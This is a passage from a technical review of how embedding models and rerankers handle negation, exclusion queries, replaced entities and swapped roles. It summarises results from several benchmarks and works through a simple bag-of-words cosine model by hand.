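*Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) reran models from the first study, and each scored within 0.3 points of its original result. The paper also tested newer models, including listwise rerankers, which the first study had left out. A listwise reranker is a general-purpose language model that receives the query and all the candidate documents in one prompt and ranks them by relevance. On NevIR, it ranks only two documents.

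| Model | Design | Parameters | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAGON | dense retriever | 110 million | 6.8% |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct | dense retriever | 1.5 billion | 11.8% |
| RepLlama | dense retriever | 7 billion | 13.0% |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | dense retriever | 7 billion | 19.0% |
| Promptriever (Mistral version) | dense retriever | 7 billion | 19.7% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | dense retriever | undisclosed | 22.6% |
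| GritLM-7B | dense retriever | 7 billion | 39.0% |
| RankLlama | cross-encoder | 7 billion | 31.6% |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | cross-encoder | 568 million | 43.5% |
| jina-reranker-v2 | cross-encoder | 278 million | 65.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | listwise reranker | 7 billion | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o | listwise reranker | undisclosed | 70.1% |
| o3-mini | listwise reranker | undisclosed | 77.3% |

Of the nine newer dense retrievers in the study, only GritLM-7B beat random ranking. Size doesn't easily explain its lead, since Promptriever builds on the same kind of 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and scored half as much. GritLM can generate both text and embeddings, and van den Elsen and colleagues suggest that this may help it with negation, but they didn't test the idea. GritLM's result shows that a model can score well above chance with one vector per document.

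Size explains even less among the cross-encoders. The Jina reranker, with 278 million parameters, got twice as many pairs right as RankLlama, which has 7 billion. Van den Elsen and colleagues suspect that Jina's training data contained more negation, or better examples of it, but this is a guess because the data isn't public.

Listwise rerankers scored from 11.4% for a small Qwen2 model to 77.3% for o3-mini, which reasons before answering. Some of the remaining errors involve more than negation. In one item, the query asks about an officially organised event, and the paragraphs differ in whether the invitations were to formal or informal exhibitions, so choosing between them requires some knowledge of how events work. Adding five solved examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 70.1% to 76.9%, close to o3-mini's, but lowered Mistral's from 46.3% to 39.0%.

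o3-mini dates from January 2025, so 77.3% is not a good guide to what current language models would score.

### Searching instead of choosing between two

We can't yet learn much about the newest embedding models from NevIR scores published in 2026. The other dense retrievers in *NSFL* are also older. E5-base-v2 got 19.1% of pairs right, and a version of it trained for queries that combine sets got 11.7%.

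Bian and colleagues used a somewhat newer model in experiments published in October 2026. They put the 2,081 distinct passages of the NevIR test set into one collection and searched it with a hybrid of three methods. A dense retriever from the Qwen3-Embedding series had 70% of the weight. BM25 and a learned sparse retriever, which uses a neural network to assign weights to words, had 15% each.

The hybrid ranked the right passage above its near-twin for 52.3% of queries but got both queries right in only 10.8% of pairs. In roughly 83% of pairs, the same passage ranked higher for both queries. The hybrid was still good at finding passages on the right subject. Both passages were in the top ten for 93% of queries, with average ranks of 4.0 for the right one and 4.2 for the other. A user would usually find the right passage near the top of the list, close to one that differs on the point they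 asked about.

The 10.8% score comes from a hybrid of the Qwen3 model and BM25, not from Qwen3 alone. BM25 can barely distinguish between the paired documents in NevIR, so including it probably makes the hybrid less responsive to the query's negation. Bian and colleagues also took the weights from a system for Chinese text and didn't adjust them. They warn against comparing their figures directly with the published NevIR scores.

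Rerankers helped a lot in this setting. When bge-reranker-v2-m3 rescored the top 20 passages, accuracy by pair rose to 43.4%, almost exactly what van den Elsen and colleagues found for it with two passages. Qwen3-14B, a language model prompted to grade each passage from 0 to 4, reached 59.0%. Passages with the same grade stayed in the hybrid's original order.

Qwen3-14B gave both passages the same grade for 27% of queries, usually a 4, which means the passage explicitly satisfies everything in the query. When the grades differed, the right passage got the higher one 92% of the time. So the model's typical error was accepting both passages rather than grading the wrong one higher, much like the Qwen3 cross-encoder that accepted arguments for the wrong side of a debate. Some of the ties may be fair, since the human reviewer also found quite a few.

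### CoverageBench-Negate

*Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoverageBench-Negate, the largest recent test. It contains 63,372 pairs, each made up of an original document and an edited copy. It builds on CoverageBench, which measures whether the top search results together contain all the claims that a complete answer needs. The test includes two of the stronger current embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and Jina v5 (the small text version).

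For each claim, the language model Llama-3.3-70B wrote a contradictory claim. It then found the passage in a document that supported the original claim and rewrote only that passage. In one example, it changed a statement that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" to say that it "often remains elevated". Like this one, some edits contain no negative word and instead use an antonym, reverse a direction or change a quantity. The researchers began with 116,842 links between claims and documents. The model couldn't find a supporting passage for 36% of them, and other checks removed another 10%.

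Abrishamchian and colleagues then compared each retriever's scores for the two versions on the same query. The table shows the percentage of pairs where the original scored higher.

| Size of the edit | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Jina v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (under 2% of the document) | 83.9% | 58.1% | 56.3% |
| Small | 72.1% | 54.0% | 50.9% |
| Medium | 65.7% | 54.2% | 49.9% |
| Large | 61.3% | 55.2% | 50.9% |
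| Vast (over 25%) | 61.4% | 60.5% | 55.2% |
| All pairs | 68.8% | 56.0% | 52.2% |

On the smallest edits, BM25 ranked the original above the edited version in 84% of pairs, and the embedding models did in fewer than 60%. These numbers don't quite support Abrishamchian and colleagues' conclusion that the dense retrievers "cannot reliably tell the original from its negation" and that BM25 discriminates far better.

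The main problem is that a retriever shouldn't be expected to prefer the original, because the query describes a topic and doesn't state the claim that changed. For a search about a child's blood count after an infection, a document saying the count returns to normal and one saying it often stays high are both relevant. CoverageBench-Negate counts the edited document as useful evidence because it supports the contradictory claim. A retriever that correctly favoured neither version would score about 50%.

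A score of 50% doesn't prove that a retriever failed to notice the edit, because it records only which version scored higher. A model that gave the two versions very different scores would also get 50% if it favoured the original for half the queries and the edited copy for the other half. The size of the gap between the scores is more informative. For Qwen3, the median gap on tiny edits was only 0.01, so these edits barely affected the score. Even a gap of 0.01, though, can move a document several places when many others have similar scores.

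BM25's 84% needs a different explanation, since only word counts and document length affect its score. If the query contains "normal" and the edit replaces "normal" with "elevated", the edited document loses a match. Inserting a "not" that isn't in the query lowers the score only by lengthening the document, but that is enough for the original to score higher. One extra word in a long document usually changes a BM25 score by a few hundredths at most, and the median gap for tiny edits was 0.13, so lost query words are probably the main cause. This would also explain why the preference for the original weakens as edits grow, because a longer rewrite can add query words as well as remove them.

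By the same mechanism, BM25 would tend to favour the edited document if the user had asked why a blood count stays elevated. NevIR guards against this with its second query and its ban on distinguishing words.

The comparison also has two smaller problems. It includes only pairs where both versions were in a retriever's top 1,000 results, which left 28,952 pairs for BM25 and 47,054 for Qwen3, so the columns of the table describe different sets of documents. Some edits also failed to remove the original claim. Two people checked 120 pairs, and one judged that the edited document no longer supported the claim in 88% of them, while the other put it at only 58%. A long document can make the same point in several places, and if an edit leaves its meaning mostly unchanged, a similar score is not a retrieval error.

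Abrishamchian and colleagues also added the edited documents to the collection and measured how many claims the top 20 results covered, now including the contradictory claims. Averaged over six datasets, the share of claims covered fell by 0.145 for BM25 and by about 0.18 for the two embedding models. Because they had started higher, the embedding models had relative losses of 23% to 24%, similar to BM25's 21%. Some loss was inevitable because the number of claims nearly doubled while the list stayed at 20 results. On a second measure, which gives less credit for documents that repeat a claim already covered, the embedding models lost more than BM25 even in relative terms (22% and 25%, against 17%).

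CoverageBench-Negate shows that reversing one claim in a document hardly changes the score an embedding model gives it for a query on the general topic. Testing whether the model can tell the two versions apart would require searching for the original claim, then for the contradictory one, and checking whether the versions change order.

### When the negation is in the query

A user can also put the negation in the query, as in "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?", an example from van den Elsen and colleagues. The documents may contain no negation. The retriever has to detect that a word in the query names something the user doesn't want.

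*ExcluIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of 3,452 queries that each exclude some information. Like BoolQuestions, which covers queries with "and", "or" and "not", it puts the logical operator in the query. The researchers took pairs of related documents from HotpotQA, a set of questions that need two documents to answer. For each pair, ChatGPT wrote a query relevant to both documents, added a condition rejecting the information in one of them, and rephrased the result to sound more natural. Seventeen workers corrected or discarded queries. The final queries average about 22 words, twice the length of those in NevIR.

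One of them asks who was involved in the 2001 film *Blow*, aside from Bob Dylan's part in the soundtrack. The right document is an article about the film, and the wrong one is about a Dylan song that the film features. A model gets the item right if it ranks the film article higher. Random guessing scores 50% on average, and Zhang and colleagues put human performance at 100%.

BM25 scored 53.5%, barely above chance. Most neural models scored between 50% and 71%, and their training data made a noticeable difference. Sentence-T5, a dense retriever, got 55.4% after training on HotpotQA and 67.8% after training on Natural Questions, whose queries are more varied.

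Several models took both tests, and the results don't line up:

| Model | Design | NevIR (chance 25%) | ExcluIR (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | dense retriever | 8.1% | 69.0% |
| multi-qa-mpnet-base-dot-v1 | dense retriever | 11.1% | 68.4% |
| stsb-roberta-large | cross-encoder | 24.9% | 50.3% |
| qnli-electra-base | cross-encoder | 34.1% | 53.9% |
| MonoT5-3B | cross-encoder | 50.6% | 70.7% |

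The two studies may have used different versions of MonoT5, but other models show the same pattern. The dense retriever all-mpnet-base-v2 is well below chance on NevIR but almost level with the best cross-encoders on ExcluIR. By contrast, qnli-electra-base is one of the better models in the 2023 NevIR results but close to chance on ExcluIR.

The documents account for at least part of this. NevIR's paragraphs are almost identical, so matching the query's subject doesn't help. In ExcluIR, the two documents have different subjects, and the query is often mostly about the right one. A model that ignored "aside from" could still rank the article about *Blow* above the one about the song, because the query is about a film. ExcluIR also has only one query per pair of documents, so a model never has to reverse its ranking. A score of 69% therefore doesn't mean that a model handled the exclusion correctly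 in 69% of cases, or even in the 19 points above chance.

ExcluIR is hard because its queries include the name of the thing the user wants to exclude. This especially hurts late-interaction models. After training on Natural Questions, the late-interaction model ColBERT scored 60.0%, while the dense retriever GTR scored 68.3%. Zhang and colleagues examined a query that excluded the Decemberists, a band. The band's name matched its own article very strongly and raised the score of that unwanted document, while the word expressing the exclusion matched little.

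Newer embedding models still retrieve the excluded document most of the time. In *E-SENS*, Kim, Myung and Han (2026) ran the ExcluIR queries against the whole collection of 90,406 documents. All four models they tested had the right document in the top five for about 94% of queries. The excluded document was also in the top five for 88% to 89% of queries with OpenAI's two text-embedding-3 models, and for 73% to 74% with the two Qwen3-Embedding models. Within each family, the larger model did no better. These figures don't measure which document ranked first, and a related document may well belong in the top five when the collection has little else on the subject.

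Another result suggests that naming the thing to exclude makes these retrievers more likely to return it. Kim and colleagues had a language model remove the exclusion from each query, so that a request for the location of one airport "without bringing up" another became a request for the first airport's location. With the rewritten queries, the retrievers returned the excluded document substantially less often but missed the right document somewhat more often.

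Removing every document that mentions the excluded item wouldn't work either, because a document that contains the answers the user wants can also mention the one they want to exclude. In another ExcluIR query, the user asks what major events the American football player D. C. Jefferson experienced in 2013 besides that year's NFL draft. The right document is his biography, which mentions the draft as well as his arrest and his release by the Arizona Cardinals later that year.

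NevIR requires a model to understand what a document denies, while ExcluIR requires it to exclude something the query mentions. When van den Elsen and colleagues trained four types of model on one benchmark and tested them on the other, only the cross-encoder improved.

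## How well do embeddings register a replaced entity or a swapped role?

The two paragraphs in a NevIR pair concern the same people and places but differ in what is negated. A retriever can also mistake who or what a text is about. Suppose an editor wants to check the claim "Norway will accept Denmark's offer". The search may return a report that Sweden will accept the offer, which replaces an entity, or a report that Denmark will accept Norway's offer, which swaps the roles. It may also miss the right document, a long survey of Nordic trade that mentions Norway's decision in one line.

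The retriever scores a wrong text too high in the Swedish report and reversed deal examples, and the right text too low in the trade survey example. A model can be good at avoiding one of these errors and bad at avoiding another, so each needs separate evidence.

### A different entity in the same statement

A knowledge graph stores facts as entities (nodes) joined by relations (edges). For example, the relation "child" joins "Henry VIII" to "Elizabeth I". In *Semantic-KG*, Wei, Morrell and colleagues (2025) edit such graphs and turn them into text, so they know exactly how two texts differ in meaning. Their four graphs cover general knowledge, finance, biomedicine and interactions between species.

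The program first picks an entity and collects some of its neighbours to form a small graph, which averages 6 to 14 nodes depending on the dataset. To replace an entity, it then substitutes another of the same type, such as a person for a person, and transfers all the old entity's relations to the new one. To replace a relation, it keeps both entities and picks a new relation from a hand-made list of changes that alter the meaning. For instance, "increases effect" can become "decreases effect", and "child" can become "parent", which has the same effect as swapping the roles of Henry and Elizabeth. Other edits delete entities or relations.

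GPT-4o then writes each graph out as a text of roughly 90 to 200 words. It also rebuilds a graph from each text, and Wei and colleagues keep only the texts whose rebuilt graph matches the original exactly. A person who read 100 of the texts found 99 faithful to their graphs.

Two texts written from the same graph are labeled similar, while a text from the original graph and one from the edited graph are labeled dissimilar. An embedding model classifies a pair as similar if the cosine similarity between the two embeddings is above a cutoff, which Wei and colleagues set on separate data. A language model is asked whether the two texts are semantically similar.

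The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of pairs called similar that really are) with recall (the share of similar pairs that the method finds). Half of the pairs are similar, so a method that always answers "similar" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} = 0.667$$

A score near 0.67 is therefore no achievement. The table gives the score for replaced relations first and for replaced entities second.

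| Model | General knowledge | Finance | Species | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.884 / 0.946 | 0.690 / 0.968 | 0.753 / 0.795 | 0.655 / 0.986 |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | 0.840 / 0.945 | 0.725 / 0.951 | 0.721 / 0.763 | 0.715 / 0.972 |
| Sentence-T5-base | 0.667 / 0.920 | 0.824 / 0.970 | 0.105 / 0.714 | 0.810 / 0.973 |
| GPT-4o (language model) | 0.731 / 0.930 | 0.852 / 0.951 | 0.774 / 0.955 | 0.943 / 0.958 |
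| Gemini 1.5 Pro (language model) | 0.778 / 0.967 | 1.000 / 0.984 | 0.758 / 0.877 | 0.974 / 0.947 |

All three embedding models did better on replaced entities than on replaced relations in every dataset. Apart from one odd score for Sentence-T5-base on species, the gap was largest for text-embedding-3-large in biomedicine, where it detected nearly every replaced entity but did no better on relations than a program that always answers "similar". The language models' scores on entities and relations were closer. GPT-4o beat text-embedding-3-large on replaced relations in three of the four datasets, and Gemini did slightly better on relations than on entities in two. Both language models date from 2024, so current ones may well score higher.

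Sentence-T5-base's score of 0.105 is oddly low. Because half of the pairs were similar, it means that the model accepted at most about one in nine of the truly similar pairs. The most likely cause is a cutoff that was far too strict for these texts, in which case the score is weak evidence about the vectors.

A replaced entity may be easy to detect because it brings in a new name. When GPT-4o writes a graph out twice, it can vary almost everything except the names, so a name that appears in only one text reveals the edit. ROUGE-1, a score that counts shared words, got 0.86 on replaced entities in general knowledge, 0.81 in finance and 0.90 in species, where it beat text-embedding-3-large. The edits can also be extensive, numbering up to 70% of the graph's node count. The embedding models' high scores show that new names change the vectors, but not that the models distinguish entities any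 better than a word count does.

Entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same business or person, is harder because the name often stays the same. For *Domain-Specific Text Embedding Models for Entity Resolution*, Narayana, Srivardhani and Konda (2026) wrote triplets of artificial records. In one triplet, the anchor lists Horizon Technologies Limited at Suite 4, 28 King Street, London. The matching record abbreviates "Limited", "Suite", "Street" and "United Kingdom". The non-matching record has the same full company name but an address on Queen Street, Manchester.

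Counting shared words gives the wrong answer here. The anchor shares 11 of 20 distinct words with the match (55%) and 11 of 19 with the non-match (58%), because abbreviations remove as many shared words from the match as the new address removes from the non-match.

Narayana and colleagues tested two older but widely used embedding models on 2,000 triplets. A model passed a triplet if the match scored at least a set margin higher than the non-match. They then fine-tuned both models on 6,130 similar triplets and tested them again.

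| Required margin | BGE-base, before → after | all-MiniLM-L6-v2, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60.9% → 98.6% | 64.3% → 93.1% |
| 0.20 | 41.9% → 96.9% | 49.4% → 89.0% |
| 0.30 | 15.3% → 92.7% | 37.9% → 83.1% |

Before fine-tuning, the models missed even the smallest margin in more than a third of cases. A model can miss the margin and still rank the match above the wrong record. Narayana and colleagues write that both models generally ranked the match higher, but they give no figure. A fixed margin is also harder to meet for a model whose cosines all lie close together, which could explain why BGE fell so far behind MiniLM at 0.30 after nearly matching it at 0.10.

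Fine-tuning produced large gains on test records containing businesses and people that the models had not seen in training. But the same rules produced the training and test records, so the models may have learned those rules more than they learned about identity. Some of the rules are conventions. For example, an Elena Okonkwo at a different address in Lagos counts as a different person, although a real database might well hold one woman's old and new addresses.

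### The same entities in exchanged roles

A role swap adds no new names, so a model has to use word order or grammar to detect it. *How Well Do Text Embedding Models Understand Syntax?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with "Cats chase mice" and "Mice chase cats". SBERT and SimCSE, two embedding models popular at the time, both gave the pair a high similarity.

Their test set, SR, uses sentences from six existing datasets. ChatGPT rearranged the concepts in each sentence, turning "Tom likes Taylor Swift" into "Taylor Swift likes Tom", and then graded how similar the two versions were in meaning. The researchers computed the rank correlation between each model's cosine similarities and those grades, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The average correlation was 0.20 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, 0.25 for OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and 0.42 for Sentence-T5-XL,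 the best of the twelve models.

These numbers are a poor measure of role swaps alone because the same part of the test includes reorderings that keep the meaning, such as moving "because he was interested in history" to the front of a sentence. ChatGPT also graded its own work. Its grades correlated well with people's (0.84) on an ordinary similarity dataset, but that dataset wasn't made of swapped sentences. The averages are also uncertain, because the paper gives 0.31 for the OpenAI model in its text and 0.25 in its table.

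Two newer tests isolate the role swap by converting a sentence into a graph of who did what to whom, editing the graph and generating a new sentence from it. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 29 embedding models. For the original "The snake bites the tiger", the paraphrase might be "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent" and the swapped version "The tiger bites the snake". The models should place the paraphrase closer to the original. The table shows how often they failed by scoring the edited sentence at least as high as the paraphrase.

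| Edit | Failures |
|---|---|
| Antonym | 31.0% |
| Negation | 29.2% |
| Role swap | 20.8% |
| Part of the sentence removed | 10.3% |
| Word replaced by a more general one | 8.7% |

So the models mishandled about one swap in five, which is fewer than for negation. In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) extended the method to other languages and found the opposite. Their test uses a translation instead of a paraphrase. For example, a model should place a Romansh sentence meaning "The doctor believes the treatment works" closer to that English sentence than to one saying the doctor doesn't believe it. A model that guessed at random would score 50%.

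They tested 17 embedding models, including several current ones. These are some of the results on sentences in 200 languages:

| Model | Role swap | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Multilingual E5-large-instruct | 88.2% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 82.1% | 88.0% |
| EmbeddingGemma (300 million parameters) | 76.5% | 87.1% |
| Jina v5 (small) | 74.4% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 68.2% | 71.5% |

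Fifteen of the 17 models did better on negation than on role swaps. Larger Qwen3 models did better than smaller ones, but the largest still scored below LaBSE, which has far fewer parameters. LaBSE had an advantage because its developers trained it to match sentences with their translations, which is nearly the same task as the test. The Qwen3 models also had some help, since the researchers instructed them to represent every detail of the text.

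The percentages can understate or overstate how well the models register roles. They average over many languages that the models barely know, so accuracy in German or Spanish is probably higher. But some swapped sentences are strange enough for a model to reject without registering the roles. One original sentence describes an effect that a team was looking for, caused by tidal forces between two galaxies. In the swapped version, a tide looks at effects and the team forces a galaxy's dark matter to darken. A model that rejects this version may still confuse cats chasing mice with mice chasing cats.

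Two tests from the same research group disagree about which edit is harder to detect, and one likely reason is word overlap. *Sentence Smith* tests whether a model places the original sentence closer to a reworded paraphrase than to the edited sentence. An edit that keeps most of the original words therefore tends to be harder to detect, and adding "not" keeps nearly all of them. This effect mostly disappears in ALEE, which compares a foreign sentence with two English versions that share few words with it. The tests also define swaps differently. *Sentence Smith* exchanges any two nodes of the graph at random, while ALEE exchanges the one who acts and the one acted on. *Sentence Smith* also kept only edits that another model confidently judged to contradict the original, which may have removed the subtler swaps. Both studies suggest that current models miss a substantial share of role swaps,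 but they don't settle whether a swap is harder to detect than a negation.

A model can fail on swaps even if its vectors contain information about roles. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tries to rebuild the embeddings of simple sentences from pairs of words and roles, such as "coach" as the subject. It leaves some pairs out when fitting the method, then tests it on sentences that contain them. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the rebuilt vectors account for 93.5% of the variation in the real ones, which suggests the model encodes roles in a regular way. But most of the variation probably comes from which words a sentence contains, so two sentences with swapped roles could still have very similar embeddings.

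### An entity lost in a longer passage

Small differences get harder to detect as a text grows. In ALEE, where each edit changed only one sentence, accuracy was about 15% to 16% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences. Ordinary search has a related problem when the query names something a passage mentions only in passing, or a person who rarely appeared in the model's training data.

Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) found early evidence of this in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*. They turned facts from Wikidata, a public database, into plain questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?". The resulting set, EntityQuestions, has up to 1,000 questions for each of 24 relations. They measured how often BM25 and DPR, an early dense retriever, returned a correct passage in their top 20 results from about 21 million Wikipedia passages.

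| Questions | DPR, trained on Natural Questions | DPR, trained on four datasets | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.1% | 79.4% | 64.4% |
| EntityQuestions, average | 49.7% | 56.7% | 72.0% |
| "What is the capital of …?" | 77.3% | 78.9% | 90.6% |
| "Where was … born?" | 25.4% | 41.8% | 75.3% |
| "Who is …'s child?" | 19.2% | 33.8% | 85.0% |

DPR did much better than BM25 on Google searches but much worse on questions that look easier. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021), which proposes a remedy, reports slightly different averages, 56.6% for DPR and 70.8% for BM25, because it averages over all the questions instead of over the 24 relations.

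DPR did well on questions about people with many links on Wikipedia and much worse on questions about obscure people, while BM25 was less sensitive to fame. The form of the question also affected DPR's accuracy. Training it on birthplace questions about other people, whose names shared no tokens with those in the test, raised its accuracy on birthplace questions from 25.4% to 73.9%.

DPR has separate networks for questions and passages, so Sciavolino and colleagues could retrain one at a time. Retraining only the passage network brought accuracy to 72.8%, compared with 45.4% for retraining only the question network. The main weakness was therefore in the passage vectors. Before retraining, the vectors for passages that answered birthplace questions were clustered together, which suggests that they represented the general subject, a person's life, better than the person's identity.

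This makes it hard to assign the failures on EntityQuestions to a single type. If DPR ranks twenty other people's biographies first, it has failed both to match the right name and to reject the wrong ones. *Dense X Retrieval* (2023) describes a similar error by another dense retriever, GTR, which retrieved a passage about Super Bowl 5 for a question about Super Bowl 50. DPR is also long out of date, so its score isn't a reliable estimate for current models.

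Xu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries*, tested newer embedding models on CapRetrieval, a dataset that imitates searching the photos on a phone. They collected images from personal albums and captioned them with GPT-4o. The 3,024 captions average 31 tokens, and the 404 queries, such as "gym", "wedding" and "a sleeping baby", average under four. The retriever searches only the captions, so mistakes in describing the photos don't affect the result.

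Two researchers independently graded every query-caption pair, more than 1.2 million of them, as not, weakly or strongly relevant. Most retrieval datasets label only a few documents per query, so a retriever can lose marks for returning a good document that nobody labelled. Grading every pair largely avoids this problem.

The table shows nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the first ten results are ordered. The dataset was originally in Chinese, and the English version is a checked translation. The BGE models used for the two languages are different.

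| Method | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.665 | 0.696 |
| BGE, 0.1 billion parameters | 0.789 | 0.673 |
| BGE, 0.3 billion | 0.792 | 0.619 |
| GTE, 0.1 billion | 0.797 | 0.758 |
| GTE, 1.5 billion | 0.774 | 0.720 |
| GTE, 7 billion | 0.866 | 0.834 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.846 | 0.784 |
| People (a tenth of the queries) | 0.978 | – |

The best models register replaced entities and swapped roles fairly well, but people do much better. Larger models don't reliably score higher, since the smallest GTE model beat the one with 1.5 billion parameters in both languages. All the embedding models beat BM25 by a clear margin in Chinese, but in English both BGE models scored below it.

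The small Chinese BGE model is weaker on the simplest queries than its average suggests. For queries that named a single object, person, place or concept, BM25 ordered the results better than BGE 40% of the time and worse 28% of the time. BM25 matches exact words, which works well when the query is just a word that appears in the caption. For queries with complex conditions, BGE did better on 73% and BM25 on 7%.

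For one English query, "watermelon", the larger BGE model gave a cosine of 0.60 to a caption about a basket of fruit with lettuce, kiwis and cherry tomatoes, and 0.55 to one about a tricycle loaded with watermelons outside a store. The first caption doesn't mention watermelon, but all of it is about fresh produce. The second caption's vector has to represent a vehicle and a shop as well as the fruit. The model ranked the captions by overall subject, which is reasonable in many searches but put the wrong caption first here.

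Other errors involve general knowledge. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* describes a search for "fried chicken" in which every BGE and GTE model ranked a table of grilled skewers, French fries and spring rolls above a voucher for McDonald's spicy chicken wings. The correct ranking depends on knowing that the wings are fried. Similarly, the query "purple flower" should match a caption about a lavender field that doesn't mention its colour. CapRetrieval therefore tests general knowledge as well as whether embeddings lose entities, and its entities are mostly everyday things, not the obscure names that DPR failed on. Some of the weakness comes from training, since fine-tuning on generated keywords lifted the smallest BGE model above GTE's 7-billion-parameter model on the Chinese data.

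### Is a wrong entity easier to detect than a negation?

None of these studies applies negation, entity replacement and role swaps to the same sentences with the same models. Their scores also have different baselines, such as 25% on NevIR and 0.667 on *Semantic-KG*.

Word overlap makes the sizes of the effects even harder to compare. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), a statement with its meaning reversed shares about 72% of its words with the original, while a faithful rewrite shares about 6%. The same model will show a much larger failure on such pairs than on pairs where the reversal and the rewrite keep equally many words. *Semantic-KG* uses new wording for both texts in every pair, which is one reason its results look so much better than those on negation.

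We can still make a rough comparison for text-embedding-3-large. It averaged 0.92 on replaced entities and 0.75 on replaced relations in *Semantic-KG*, and van den Elsen and colleagues found that it got 22.6% of pairs right on NevIR. NevIR is harder because the model has to reverse its ranking when the query is reversed. But the two *Semantic-KG* scores come from the same test and scoring rule, and on that test the model was clearly better at detecting a new name than a changed relation between the same names. Replaced relations are the closest change in that dataset to a negation or a role swap. So a different entity is probably the easiest of these changes for an embedding to register, at least when its name shares little with the old one.

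### Full and partial replacement

A full replacement is plausibly easier to detect than a partial one because more of the text changes, but there is very little direct evidence on this. *Semantic-KG* includes edits that range from slight to extensive, but it gives every edited pair the same label, dissimilar. Wei and colleagues mention grading pairs by the number of edits as a possible extension. The entity-resolution records include cases where only the address changes and cases where the person is someone else with a similar name, but the published pass rates combine them.

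ALEE's results show that one altered sentence is harder to detect in a paragraph than alone, which suggests that one altered name should be harder to detect in a text full of correct ones. However, ALEE's edits are negations, role swaps, antonyms and more general terms, and none replaces one named entity with another. A direct test would replace one name in a text, then several, then all of them, using a matched paraphrase as the control for each version.

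## Why do texts with opposite meanings get similar vectors?

A model simple enough to work out by hand reproduces much of this pattern. Give every word a vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the vectors of all other words, and represent a sentence by the average of its word vectors. The sentence "Norway will accept an offer from Denmark on fishing" has nine different words. Cosine ignores length, so we can use the sum of the vectors instead of the average. Nine perpendicular unit vectors add up to a vector of length √9, and adding "not" makes the length √10. The two sentences have nine words in common, so their cosine is

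$$\frac{9}{\sqrt{9}\,\sqrt{10}} = 0.949$$

For a sentence of $n$ different words, adding $k$ new ones gives a cosine of $\sqrt{n/(n+k)}$, and replacing $k$ of them gives $1 - k/n$.

| Edit | Example | Same claim? | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two words exchanged | Denmark will accept an offer from Norway on fishing. | no | 1.000 |
| One "not" added | Norway will not accept an offer from Denmark on fishing. | no | 0.949 |
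| Two different negating words added | Norway will never not accept an offer from Denmark on fishing. | roughly | 0.905 |
| One word replaced | Norway will accept an offer from Finland on fishing. | no | 0.889 |
| Three words replaced | Sweden will accept an offer from Finland on trade. | no | 0.667 |
| Three words replaced, same meaning | Norway will approve a proposal from Denmark on fishing. | yes | 0.667 |

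The paraphrase ties for last place with a sentence about a different deal between different countries. The double negation roughly restores the original claim but is further from the original than the reversal is. This happens at any text length, because the second negating word is another word that the original lacks. Using "not" twice would lower the cosine further, to 0.832, because the two copies point in the same direction and add up instead of cancelling. In a text of 100 different words, adding one "not" leaves the cosine at 0.995.

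Trained encoders differ from this baseline in several ways. They give words with related meanings similar vectors, so "approve a proposal" lies close to "accept an offer" and the paraphrase should score well above 0.667. Opposites such as "accept" and "reject" also tend to get similar vectors, because they occur in similar contexts. Attention changes the vectors of words around a "not", and token vectors reflect word order, so a role swap no longer scores exactly 1. There is little direct evidence on whether current retrievers make the same error as the baseline on double negation.

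Embeddings can depart only slightly from the baseline. For the 44-word Fulbright sentence, which repeats three of its words, the baseline predicts a similarity of about 0.991 after adding "not" and 0.982 after adding "very well". The SONAR embeddings that Kersting and colleagues used gave 0.98 and 0.96. Both edits moved the vector somewhat further than the baseline predicts, but adding "very well", which doesn't reverse the meaning, still moved it more than adding "not".

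Researchers have offered four explanations for why trained encoders behave much like an average of words. Shared words may dominate the pooled vector, the training data may contain too few negations, the contrastive loss may seldom require the encoder to separate opposite meanings, or a single cosine may not suit every purpose.

### How much shared words count

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* measured the effect of shared words separately from the effect of meaning. It paired each of 20 statements with four variants, which shared either many or few words with the statement and either kept or reversed its meaning. Seven embedding models in nine configurations scored the 80 pairs.

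The cosines separated high-overlap pairs from low-overlap pairs almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 0.975 and 1.000. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The AUROC for separating pairs that kept the meaning from pairs that reversed it ranged from 0.440 to 0.815.

The comparison favours overlap, because the high- and low-overlap variants differed by about 65 percentage points in the share of words they had in common with the statement. When the test compared pairs whose overlap differed by only 8 to 16 points, the AUROC for overlap fell to between 0.62 and 0.93. Even among pairs of the same kind, cosine tended to rise with overlap, with median rank correlations of 0.35 and 0.43 on the two tasks. These moderate correlations leave room for other influences. The best encoders separated reversals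 from paraphrases fairly well when both shared the same number of words with the original.

Word overlap explains why a negated sentence's vector starts out close to the original's, but not why the two stay close after training. Training could teach an encoder to give "not" far more weight than "the".

### A "not" that is present but weak

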